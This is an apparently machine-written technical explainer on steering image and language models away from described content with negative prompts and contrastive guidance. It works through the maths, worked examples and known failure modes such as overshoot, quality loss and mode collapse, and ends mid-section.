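# Steering generative models away from a described behaviour at inference time: reliability and failure modes

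## How a model is steered away from a description

Contrastive guidance steers a generative model as it generates its output. At each step the model makes two predictions, one based on a description of what the user wants and the other based on a description of what the user does not want, or on no description at all. The software exaggerates the difference between the two and continues from the result. Image generators offer this method through the negative prompt, a second text box where users describe what they don't want in the picture. Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to language models to steer them away from toxic text, gender stereotypes and other unwanted output.

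Negative guidance is useful for safety work because it requires only a short description of the unwanted content, without retraining the model or drawing up a list of banned words. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024), safety drives most of the research interest in the method, with sexual and violent images as the usual target. Its reliability depends on how the guidance arithmetic changes the model's predictions.

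### How the two kinds of model generate

A diffusion model makes an image out of noise. Its developers take real images and add random noise in many small steps, often about a thousand, until only something like television static remains. They then train a neural network to predict the added noise from the noisy image and the step number. To generate an image, the software starts with fresh static, uses the network to predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean image is left.

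Aboulalaâ (2026) describes this procedure in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, along with the fact that guidance relies on, which is that the predicted noise equals the score up to a scale factor and a change of sign. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, so it gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most raise that image's probability.

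In a text-conditioned diffusion model, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network receives as an additional input at every denoising step. Training on captioned images makes the network predict different noise for "a photo of a cat" than for "a photo of a dog", and the score points toward images that fit the prompt.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the network outputs a real number for each token, called its logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives every token a probability. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant shared by all tokens, so the formulas that follow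 can use either. Conditioning on a prompt requires no extra mechanism, because the prompt is the beginning of the text that the model continues.

### From Bayes' rule to the negative prompt

Guidance began as a way of trading variety for quality in diffusion models. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognise a label c in noisy images x, and used it to push sampling toward images that the classifier recognised with confidence. In effect they sampled from the model's own distribution multiplied by a power of the classifier's probability:

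p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w

Increasing w shifts the product towards unmistakable examples of c. But the classifier had to be trained separately on noisy images, and some suspected that the procedure merely fooled it, as an adversarial attack would.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) equals p(x | c) × p(c) / p(x). The term p(c) does not depend on the image, so p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), the factor by which the label makes the image more probable. A model that can generate both with and without a label therefore already contains a classifier of sorts. Putting the ratio in place of the classifier gives

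p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

A diffusion model supplies scores and not probabilities, so the remaining move is to take the logarithm and then the gradient. The product becomes a sum and the exponent a multiplier:

score(x | c) + w × [score(x | c) − score(x)]

Noise predictions are scores up to a common factor, so the same combination holds for them. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a label by blanking out the label at random during training. They warned that the derivation assumes exact scores, whereas the output of an unconstrained neural network need not be the gradient of any log-probability, so in general there is no classifier for which their formula gives the true guided score.

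The algebra does not require the second prediction to come from an empty prompt. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, a paper on negative guidance for fast image generators, report that users found they could replace the empty prompt with a description of unwanted content. The ratio is then p(x | wanted) / p(x | unwanted), and applying Bayes' rule again shows that it is proportional to the odds that the image fits the wanted description rather than the unwanted one. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) uses the same division to define a NOT operator for images.

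The text whose influence the software amplifies is the positive condition, and the text (or empty prompt) from which it pushes the output away is the negative condition. With p_pos and p_neg for the model's probabilities under each, the target is

p_pos × (p_pos / p_neg)^w, rescaled to sum to one

This is the tilted distribution, and w is the guidance strength. When w = 0, the ratio drops out and the model generates as usual under the positive condition.

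### The image rule, the text rule and the anchor

The instructions for a single step of the method have nearly the same form in both kinds of model. In the table, ε stands for a noise prediction.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| What the software combines | Noise predictions, one number per pixel value | Log-probabilities, one number per token |
| Step from the positive prediction | ε_pos + w × (ε_pos − ε_neg) | log p_pos + w × (log p_pos − log p_neg) |
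| The same step from the negative prediction | ε_neg + (1 + w) × (ε_pos − ε_neg) | log p_neg + (1 + w) × (log p_pos − log p_neg) |
| Afterwards | Remove some of the combined noise | Apply softmax and pick a token |

The subtraction acts on whole predictions. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) points out that a negative prompt recombines two outputs of the same denoiser rather than subtracting words from the positive prompt. For text, the software can compute the tilted distribution exactly at each token because the vocabulary is finite. For images, it only follows a direction that would lead to the tilted distribution if the scores were exact and combined as the derivation assumes.

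The anchor is the prediction from which the step starts. It is the positive prediction in the table's second row and the negative prediction in the third. Multiplying out the brackets gives (1 + w) times the positive prediction minus w times the negative in both cases, so when there are only two predictions, the choice of anchor just shifts the scale by one.

The choice of starting prediction affects the result when there are three to combine, one each for the user's prompt, the negative prompt and the empty prompt. Koulischer and colleagues describe a form of negative prompting that starts from the empty-prompt prediction and steps away from the negative one, so the empty prompt in effect serves as the positive condition. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) starts from the empty-prompt prediction even when the user has supplied a prompt, which matters mainly for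 prompts written to defeat the suppression.

Both rules require running the model twice per step, which roughly doubles the computation. Many fast image generators, trained to finish in one to eight steps, don't use this kind of guidance, and Guo and Du show that applying it to them can ruin the picture. In language models, the operator needs the logits at every token, which limits the method to open-weight models and to companies running their own models.

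### A short history, and the plausibility threshold

The idea of contrasting two predictions arose several times within about two years. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) described the unwanted behaviour to a language model by placing a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before the user's text. They noted which next words this made more probable, then scaled down the probabilities of those words in the model's prediction without the added sentence. Their formula uses the difference between the two probabilities rather than the ratio, and it never raises a word's weight before renormalisation. The method is better described as a relative of contrastive guidance than as an instance of it, but it already had the central feature of running a single model under two prompts, one of which invites the unwanted behaviour.

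Classifier-free guidance spread quickly among image generators. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which gave the text branch its name, contrasted two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues observed that small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones. They therefore ran a large "expert" (for example OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters) beside a small "amateur" (OPT-125M) and searched for text whose log-probability under the expert most exceeded its log-probability under the amateur.

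Choosing tokens only by how much more probable they are under the expert model than under the amateur leads to two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an implausible token. In one example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under the expert, but its probability under the amateur was nearly forty thousand times lower, so this gibberish had the highest contrast of all. The second is passing over an obvious continuation. After the fragment "unic", the remainder of "unicorn" has a probability close to 0.99 under both models, so there is almost no contrast and a worse token can be chosen.

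Li and colleagues corrected both problems with a plausibility threshold. Regardless of the contrast, it keeps a token only if its probability under the expert (the positive condition) is at least a fraction α of the probability of the expert's most likely token. They set α to 0.1 throughout. This excludes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves almost no token except the correct ending, so the contrast has little effect on the choice.

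O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, restored the expert's probability as a factor multiplying the ratio, which gives the method the form of the tilted distribution. The original version is the limit of infinite strength, which always chooses the token with the largest ratio among those that pass the threshold. They also tried using the large model, given incorrect worked examples, as the amateur, but this helped less than using a small model.

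From 2023 on, a separate line of work contrasted one model's predictions under two prompts. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the formula used for image models, including the negative prompt, to language models. They observed that a language model, unlike a diffusion model, needs no special training to predict without its prompt. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, contrasted a prompt with the same prompt preceded by a prefix, such as "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) contrasted a prompt containing worked reasoning with a poorer one, using a formula it credits to earlier work on context-aware decoding.

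The approach is still current. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast two system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot) and make the strength of the contrast adjustable. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) sets out the O'Brien and Lewis formula with its threshold unchanged.

### One scale for the published strengths

These authors use different letters, and sometimes the same letter for different things. The conversions to w follow from comparing exponents.

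| Source | Published formula | Guidance strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | (1 + w) × ε_pos − w × ε_neg | w as published |
| Sanchez and colleagues, and most image software | p_pos^γ / p_neg^(γ − 1) | w = γ − 1 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | p_pos × (p_pos / p_neg)^β | w = β |
| Pei and colleagues, away from the prefix | p_prefix^α × p_plain^(1 − α), α negative | w = −α |
| Pei and colleagues, toward the prefix | the same, α above 1 | w = α − 1 |
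| Dong and colleagues | z_pos + α × (z_pos − z_neg), with z for logits | w = α |

The scale usually used for image models, γ = 1 + w, causes the most confusion. On this scale, γ = 1 means no exaggeration, and γ = 7.5 means w = 6.5.

PREADD uses one formula to steer both toward and away from a description, so converting its α to w takes more care. To steer away from toxicity, Pei and colleagues set α = −1, which puts the exponent 2 on the plain prompt and −1 on the prompt with the toxic prefix. The plain prompt is the positive condition, and w is 1. To steer toward a sentiment, they set α = 2, which puts the exponent 2 on the prefixed prompt and −1 on the plain one. The prefixed prompt is now the positive condition, and w is again 1. The two settings therefore have the same strength, even though α = −1 looks weaker than α = 2.

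### One step by hand

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three words and must continue "My new neighbour is". The positive condition is that phrase alone. The negative condition puts a prefix before it stating that the text is insulting. At w = 1, the new weight of each word is its positive probability times the ratio of its positive probability to its negative probability.

| Word | p_pos | p_neg | Ratio | Weight | Guided probability |
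|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| vile | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 1.63, and dividing each by that total turns them back into probabilities. The probability of "vile" falls from one in five to one in twenty. The prefix does not affect "tall", so its weight stays at 0.30, but its probability falls because the weight of "kind" has grown so much. A plausibility threshold of α = 0.1 would set the cut-off at 0.05, a tenth of the highest positive probability, and all three words would pass.

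The text rule gives the same answer in logarithms. For "vile", log p_pos is −1.61 and log p_neg is −0.69. The guided value is −1.61 + (−1.61 + 0.69) = −2.53, and e^−2.53 ≈ 0.08. The software then picks a word, appends it to both versions of the text, and computes two distributions for the next word. A diffusion model applies the same formula to every pixel value at once. If the predicted noise for one value is 0.4 under the positive prompt and 0.1 under the negative prompt, the guided prediction at w = 1 is 0.7.

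### What a negative prompt is not

A negative prompt is easily confused with a negated instruction, which is an ordinary prompt that includes a request to leave something out. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman of the 1800s "without a mustache". The image will almost certainly include a moustache, because the text encoder handles negation poorly and mentioning a moustache makes one more likely to appear. Guo and Du report that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses can produce glasses more often than asking only for a scientist.

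With a negative prompt, the user types only "a mustache" in a separate field. The model predicts a picture with a moustache, and only the minus sign in the formula supplies the "not". This is also why the negative conditions in text experiments are worded as if to encourage the unwanted behaviour. Pei and colleagues compared PREADD with a negated instruction, which did worse than no instruction on their model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

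Contrastive guidance changes only a model's output predictions, whereas activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations.

### Four ways it can fail

In the three-word example, the push worked as its designer intended. It can fail in four ways, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Overshoot occurs when steering pushes a model's output past the intended target, making it exaggerated, distorted or biased in the opposite direction. For example, a model steered away from portraying nurses as women by default might start portraying them as men by default.

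Degraded quality means damage to the generated image or text, whatever its subject. In images, the familiar sign is oversaturation, meaning unnaturally intense colour and contrast. In text, it may be broken grammar, loss of relevance or wrong answers to questions the model could otherwise answer correctly.

Collateral suppression is the loss of acceptable content or ability that the negative description was not meant to cover. Steering away from a description of violence, for example, might remove surgery and contact sports along with assault. The output can still be of good quality, so a test of fluency or sharpness will not detect the loss.

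Failure to suppress means the unwanted content persists despite the negative condition. This can happen because the push is too weak or comes at the wrong moment, or because someone has written the positive prompt to get around it. The obvious remedy is to increase w, but that also makes the other three failures more likely.

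## Theory: what happens as guidance gets stronger

Raising w changes both the tilted distribution and how far the model's output strays from it. If the tilted distribution already contains distorted outputs, a perfect sampler would reproduce them, and only a smaller w or a different negative condition would help. If the distortion arises during denoising, a better sampler might remove it. We can distinguish the two effects in simple distributions, where every quantity has a formula.

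### Two Gaussians

Suppose an output is a single number and the model's distribution under each condition is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Up to a constant, the log-density of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)² / 2σ². The logarithm of the tilted distribution is 1 + w times this expression for the positive condition, minus w times the expression for the negative one. If both conditions have the same standard deviation, the x² terms combine to leave the original width, and the curve simply moves. Its new mean is

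μ_pos + w × (μ_pos − μ_neg)

With means of 1 and 0 and w = 6.5, the new mean is 7.5. If σ = 1, a value of 7.5 is about 1.5 billion times less likely than a value of 1 under the positive condition alone. This overshoot is present in the target before any sampler has run.

When the widths differ, w changes the spread as well. The inverse variance of the tilted distribution is

(1 + w) / σ_pos² − w / σ_neg²

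In ordinary guidance the negative condition is an empty prompt, which covers every kind of picture, so σ_neg is larger than σ_pos. The inverse variance then rises with w, and the outputs bunch together. A negative prompt can make σ_neg smaller than σ_pos, for example when someone asks for a street scene, which can vary widely, and names one specific thing to avoid.

If the positive condition has a standard deviation of 2 and the negative condition has a standard deviation of 1, with the same mean, the inverse variance becomes (1 − 3w) / 4. The variance grows from 4 at w = 0 to 40 at w = 0.3. At w = 1/3 the curve is flat, and beyond that it rises without limit as x moves away from the mean. Neither curve can be rescaled to integrate to one, so the tilted distribution no longer exists.

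This happens because a narrow bell curve falls off much faster than a broad one, so the ratio p_pos / p_neg is greatest far from the centre, where both probabilities are negligible. Once w is large enough, the ratio outweighs the factor p_pos, which otherwise keeps the output close to the request. Pushing a broad request away from a narrow description therefore favours outputs far from the description in any direction, including unrecognisable ones. Pixel values have limits and real image distributions are not Gaussian, so image software does not break down at exactly w = 1/3. But the example suggests that the safe range of w depends on how the two descriptions relate to each other, and that a strength chosen for an empty prompt may be far too high for a specific negative one.

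### Why guided diffusion misses the tilted distribution

A diffusion model works on noisy images, so to sample the tilted distribution it would need the score of that distribution after noise is added. Guidance instead tilts the noisy version of each condition's distribution. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) explains that tilting and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. The two results agree when no noise remains, but by then the sample has already followed the wrong scores for most of its path.

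Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression for the result when the sampler is deterministic. The density of an output is its tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ × w(1 + w) × ∫ g² × |score_pos − score_neg|² ds)

and then rescaled. The integral runs along the path through the noise levels that ends at that output, and g² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. An output becomes less probable than the tilted distribution would make it if its path crossed regions where the two predictions disagreed strongly. The formula holds for any negative condition, provided that the tilted distribution exists at every noise level. For two Gaussians of equal width, the gap between the scores is the same everywhere, so the correction disappears in the rescaling. In that case guided diffusion does sample the tilted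 distribution, and the overshoot to 7.5 is what a flawless sampler would deliver.

With unequal widths the sampler goes astray, and how far depends on which sampler it is. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, compared two standard ones. DDIM is deterministic once it has its starting noise, whereas DDPM adds a little fresh noise at every step. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran took a positive condition with variance 1 and a broader reference with variance 2, both centred on zero, and solved the guided equations exactly. Their formulas give these variances for the output:

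| w | Tilted distribution, 2 / (2 + w) | Guided DDPM, (2 − 2^(−2w)) / (2w + 1) | Guided DDIM, 2^(−w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Both samplers produce less varied samples than the tilted distribution would, and at w = 6.5 the variance under DDIM is about a twentieth of the tilted distribution's. On real images, the two samplers give similar-looking results, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave open why.

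For the earlier example of a broad request and a narrow negative description, the same calculation shows that guided DDIM produces a Gaussian with standard deviation 2^(1 + w). This is 2 without guidance, 4 at w = 1 and about 181 at w = 6.5. The sampler still returns samples where the tilted distribution does not exist, without warning the user.

Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out what guided DDPM does instead of sampling the tilted distribution. In the limit of very small steps, each guided step is equivalent to an ordinary DDIM step under the positive condition followed by one step of Langevin dynamics, which moves the sample a short way along a score and adds some noise. Enough Langevin steps would produce samples from the distribution to which the score belongs, here the noisy distribution tilted with strength 2w rather than w. But guided DDPM takes only one such step before the noise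 level changes, so the sample never settles into that distribution. The proof does not extend to DDIM, which is more common in practice.

### How samples end up at the edge

The clearest evidence that the sampler itself adds distortion comes from a case where the tilted distribution is the same at every guidance strength. Chidambaram and colleagues considered two classes of output that do not overlap, with an even mixture of both as the reference. Every output in the wanted class is twice as probable under the positive condition as under the mixture. This constant ratio cancels when the tilted distribution is normalised, so guidance should have no effect at any strength, but the samples crowd toward the side of the wanted class farthest from the other class.

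For classes that occupy the intervals from α₁ to α₂ and from −α₂ to −α₁, they proved that nearly all samples land in a strip just inside α₂ once w is large. The chance of missing the strip shrinks exponentially with w, while the strip's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln w). For Gaussian clusters centred on 1 and −1, which have no edge, they proved that nearly all samples exceed √w when w is large. The tilted distribution also moves outward in this case, but far less. At w = 100 it peaks at about 2.5, while √w is 10.

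The movement starts at high noise levels, where the two classes overlap. At these levels the reference score includes a pull toward the unwanted class, and guidance subtracts w times that pull. Where the unwanted class dominates, the push toward the wanted class is roughly 2w + 1 times its strength without guidance. The sample overshoots the far edge of the wanted class, enters a region with almost no data, and then drifts back to just inside the edge as the noise disappears.

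That return requires accurate scores in a region where the network has seen almost no training examples. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any average error ε in the scores, however small, there are distributions and score estimates for which a large enough w leaves nearly all samples entirely outside the data. The necessary w grows only like √(log log(1/ε)), apart from constants and minor factors. Reducing the error from one in a million to one in 10^100 raises this expression by less than half, so a more accurate network offers little protection in the worst case. But the proof relies on a constructed bad case and doesn't show that every error of a given size does this much harm.

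Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, proved that the outward push also occurs in Gaussian mixtures of any dimension, provided the wanted class lies on the outside of the mixture. They linked the enlarged values to oversaturated colours in real images.

### Why the overshoot can vanish in high dimensions

Intuitions from one or two dimensions can mislead about images, which have many thousands. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) studied two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, again with the mixture of both as the reference and with exact scores. It found that guidance pushes the mean of the samples too far out and reduces their variance, as in the low-dimensional studies. But the relative overshoot is of order 1/√d, and in the limit of infinite dimensions the guided model reproduces the positive distribution exactly.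 In simulations with 10,000 samples, the distortion was clear at d = 2 and practically absent at d = 200, even at w = 15.

Their explanation divides sampling into two periods. At high noise levels, a sample could still end up in either cluster, and guidance moves it toward the wanted one faster. After a certain point, the sample's cluster is settled. The unwanted cluster then contributes almost nothing to the mixture's density nearby, so the mixture and the wanted cluster have the same score, and the guidance term is zero. Ordinary denoising does the rest and corrects the earlier overshoot.

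This does not contradict the proofs that samples move to the edge, because the two groups took different limits. Chidambaram and colleagues let w grow with the distributions fixed, while Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues fixed w and let the dimension d grow, moving the cluster centres apart in proportion to √d without widening the clusters. Widely separated clusters become distinct while the sample is still very noisy, so it has plenty of time to return. Clusters that lie close together become distinct only late, when little time is left. Both results can hold for the same model, depending on whether a prompt picks out a clearly separate kind of image or differs from the reference only in some detail.

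Real generators are probably not close to the infinite limit, since guidance in that limit has no effect on the finished distribution, and in practice it visibly changes pictures. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues measured the gap between the two predictions in several image models and found that it rose and then fell, as in their mixtures. But they rescaled each curve to run between 0 and 1, so the comparison confirms the shape of the curve without showing that the gap closes completely.

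In this model, high dimension keeps ordinary guidance from overshooting, but that result assumes that the reference contains the wanted class. A negative prompt can break this assumption. Suppose the negative condition is the other cluster alone. Near the wanted cluster, the two scores then differ by a constant amount, even as the sample settles into that cluster. If the clusters have equal width and are centred on m and −m, the formula from the two-Gaussian example puts the mean of the output at (1 + 2w) × m in any number of dimensions. At w = 1, that is three times as far from the origin as the wanted centre.

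### Overshoot and mode collapse in recent work

Many recent image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching instead of the older noise-prediction training. The network learns a velocity that carries a sample from noise to data along a path that is straight on average. Peng and Ma (2026) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* that guidance still overshoots in these models. At every step the velocity implies an estimate of the finished sample, and guidance extrapolates from the reference's estimate past the positive condition's estimate. At the first step the sample is pure noise and carries no information, so each estimate is the mean of its distribution. If the reference has mean zero and the wanted component has mean μ, guidance first aims at (1 + w) × μ.

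Peng and Ma also proved why the guidance signal does not stop a sample from moving too far from the data. They placed Gaussian components around a circle and followed a ray from the centre through the wanted component. Farther out along this ray, the probability that a point belongs to the wanted component keeps rising toward one, even after the data density starts falling toward zero. A point far outside the circle therefore almost certainly belongs to the wanted component but resembles no real data.

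They tested this on a mixture of eight components, drawing 200,000 samples per setting and comparing ordinary sampling with guidance at γ = 3 (w = 2). When they asked for a single component, the variance ratio, which measures how much of the component's spread the samples retained, fell from 0.571 to 0.135. The ratio was already well below one without guidance, probably because the solver takes a finite number of steps, so guidance accounts for only part of the loss, a fourfold reduction. The error in the mean rose from almost nothing to 0.04, which is small given where guidance initially directs the samples. The gap between the estimates closes as sampling proceeds, and the samples mostly return to the right position but do not regain their spread.

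Guidance also changed the balance among outputs that all satisfied the request. When Peng and Ma asked for any of three adjacent components with equal weights, ordinary sampling chose each about a third of the time. At w = 2, 69% of the samples came from the middle component and 16% from each neighbour. The contrast favours the middle component because it is farthest from the components outside the request. With two components whose true shares were 68% and 32%, guidance increased the larger share to 83%. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces one kind of acceptable output at the expense of others.

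Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, found an exact formula for a case with several kinds of acceptable output. Their positive distribution is a mixture of Gaussian clusters equally far from a common centre, and their reference is a single Gaussian at that centre with the same width as one cluster. They chose this setup because image models produce poorer and less detailed pictures without a prompt than with one, which suggests the reference is cruder than the positive distribution.

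In this solution, guidance has two effects. It multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by 1 + w, which is called feature magnification. It also multiplies the density by a weighting that peaks at the output the guided model would produce from starting noise of exactly zero, so samples concentrate near that output and become sparser elsewhere. With clusters at −3 and 3 and a reference centred on 0, guidance at w = 2 moves the cluster centres to −9 and 9, and the weighting then skews each cluster back toward the middle. The tilted distribution for this example also has its peaks at about −9 and 9, so the magnification is a property of the target distribution and a better sampler would not remove it.

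The collapse has a limit, because the weighting never becomes narrower than a bell curve with a standard deviation of one cluster width, however large w is. Strong guidance therefore favours one kind of output without necessarily eliminating the others.

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they had trained themselves. Stronger guidance moved clusters of images along the predicted directions and caused no net movement along random ones. They also chose prompts for which ordinary sampling split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from 512 starting noises at each strength. The version that appeared in the zero-noise image became more common as guidance increased, but some variety remained even at high strength. Because starting noise of exactly zero gave some models badly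 damaged images, the researchers approximated it by removing the coarse structure of the noise and keeping the fine detail.

### How a nonsensical token takes over

In text, the tilted distribution for the next token always exists, because the vocabulary is finite and no token has a probability of exactly zero. The problem with the tails remains, though, and explains why "NetMessage" had the highest contrast in the example from Li and colleagues. A made-up vocabulary of three tokens, two sensible and one gibberish, shows how quickly the problem grows with w.

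| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Nonsensical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pos | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| p_neg | 0.7 | 0.29999 | 0.00001 |
| Ratio | 0.86 | 1.33 | 100 |
| Guided probability, w = 1 | 45% | 46% | 9% |
| Guided probability, w = 2 | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Each unit of w multiplies the third token's weight by 100. Yet the difference between its two probabilities may be only noise, because training does little to make such small probabilities accurate. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens, and a single one with an extreme ratio is enough to distort the output when w is large. PREADD produces degenerate text when its strength is high.

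A plausibility threshold of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 0.06 and removes the token. At w = 2, the two remaining tokens have probabilities of 38% and 62%. The threshold does not prevent overshoot among the tokens that pass. It also applies to each token separately, so a text in which every token is a tenth as likely as the best alternative passes at every step. If the choices were independent, twenty such tokens would be 10^20 times less likely than the twenty best alternatives.

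### Tokens and whole sequences

One could apply the tilted distribution to complete texts, weighting each text by its total probability under the positive condition and by the ratio of the two totals. Language models instead tilt and rescale at every token, and each rescaling divides by

Z = sum over all tokens of p_pos × (p_pos / p_neg)^w

and Z depends on the text so far. It equals 1 where the two conditions give identical predictions and grows as they diverge. If Z were the same after every beginning, dividing by it would make no difference. Since it varies, tilting token by token gives a text a lower probability than the tilt over whole sequences would, relative to other texts, if the text passes through places where the predictions diverge. The correction that Jiang and Ma found for images has the same tendency.

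For example, suppose a text begins with either "Yesterday" or "Honestly", each with probability 0.5 under both conditions. After "Yesterday", the two conditions give the same probabilities for everything that follows. After "Honestly", the positive condition gives a kind remark and an insult probability 0.5 each, while the negative condition gives the kind remark 0.1 and the insult 0.9. At w = 1, token-by-token guidance leaves the two first words equally likely and reduces the probability of an insult after "Honestly" to 10%, so 5% of all texts contain an insult. Tilting whole sequences raises the share of texts that begin with "Honestly" to 74%, because Z is 2.8 after that word, and 7% of all texts then contain an insult. The whole-sequence tilt favours openings that can lead to text distinctly unlike the negative description, even though an insult is also possible after those openings.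 The usual token-by-token method is therefore more than a way to approximate the whole-sequence tilt with less compute, since in this example it suppresses insults more.

The proofs about guided text concern masked diffusion models, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves that, with exact predictions and exact integration, guidance samples the tilted distribution for a single token but not for two. This is because the two-token result is a weighted average of what token-by-token guidance would give if it filled in the left position first and what it would give if it filled in the right position first, with the same kind of rescaling by Z.

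He and colleagues also proved that, when the reference is a mixture of classes, guidance shifts probability away from outputs that the wanted class shares with other classes and toward outputs that only the wanted class produces. As w grows without limit, the shared outputs disappear. In the single-token case, an output that is equally common in two equally large classes has its weight, relative to outputs unique to the wanted class, halved with each unit of w, so about 1% of that relative weight remains at w = 6.5. The shared outputs are good examples of what the user wanted, so guidance can cause collateral suppression even when the model has no errors and the prompt is ordinary.

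Masked diffusion has a further problem that left-to-right generation avoids. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the constant Z, which an earlier and widely used form of guidance leaves in the formula. Guidance is meant to affect which token the model chooses, but Z also multiplies the rate at which the model fills in masked positions. The model therefore chooses sooner, and the solver becomes less accurate when many positions change at once. Dividing by Z, a one-line code change, restores the intended rate and improved the quality of generated images and text in their experiments. Rojas and colleagues also showed that strong guidance does harm early in sampling, when most positions are still masked, and is more useful late. In the high-dimensional image model of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, however, guidance has hardly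 any effect late in sampling, so advice about timing does not carry over from one kind of generator to the other.

### From the proofs to a negative prompt

Most of these theorems use a reference that, like an empty prompt, contains the wanted class or is broader than it. A negative prompt for nudity or violence may instead be narrower than the request, partly overlap with it or have almost nothing in common with it, and the Gaussian examples give a different outcome in each case. Jiang and Ma's formula covers all three cases, but evaluating it for a large model would require the model's exact distributions under both prompts, which nobody has. Pfrommer and colleagues use a reference that is narrower than the positive distribution as a whole, but they intended it to model a crude empty prompt and placed it at the exact centre of the request.

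Assuming exact predictions also leaves out a likely reason why guidance is useful. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that guidance could improve images either by sharpening the distribution that an ideal model would produce or by reducing the errors of the actual model. In their example, a small network has learned accurate scores near the main cluster of the data but poor ones elsewhere. Guidance reduces the effect of the network's errors by concentrating samples near the main cluster, where its scores are reliable. In theorems that assume exact scores, this concentration appears only as lost variety, although at moderate strength it may be what makes the images look right.

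The theorems also do not give the value of w at which a particular image or language model will begin to fail. That value depends on how the model represents the two descriptions and how much its predictions under them differ at each step, which researchers can only learn by measuring the model as it runs.

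## Observations of negative prompts at work inside image models

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) took measurements in Stable Diffusion 2 to find out at which denoising steps a negative prompt affects the picture and how it removes an object. They ran the model for 30 steps per image. Later work on images, video and speech has built on their results.

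### Tracking one word through the steps

In Stable Diffusion 2, text influences the image through cross-attention. Each patch of the image receives a score for each token of the prompt, and a higher score gives that token more influence on the patch. The scores for one token form a heat map over the image. Ban and colleagues averaged these maps across the network's layers but not across denoising steps, so they could see when a word began to influence the right part of the image.

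In one example, the model linked the word "glasses" in a positive prompt to a woman's head within the first four steps, but didn't link the same word in a negative prompt to her face until the eighth. The model combines its predictions for the two prompts only by subtraction at the end of each step, so it can't link "glasses" in the negative prompt to a face until one is visible in the noisy image.

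To quantify this delay, Ban and colleagues paired each negative token with the most closely related token in the positive prompt, such as "glasses" with "woman". They measured the overall size of each token's heat map in every layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, and added up the layers. The strength of the negative prompt at step t is then

r_t = total for the negative token / total for the positive token

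Ban and colleagues calculated this ratio for ten pairs of prompts and averaged it over ten random seeds, each giving different starting noise. For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at about step 5 and then fell. They interpret the peak as the moment when the negative prompt acts most strongly on the forming object, and the fall as the object disappearing. For adjectives such as "rusty", the ratio began below 1 and levelled off at about step 10, once the picture contained a coin that could look rusty.

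The ratio measures how strong the attention is but not where it falls. A peak could also come from attention to the wrong part of the picture, or from weaker attention to "woman". The heat maps show location, but only for a few examples.

### Cancelling an object as it forms

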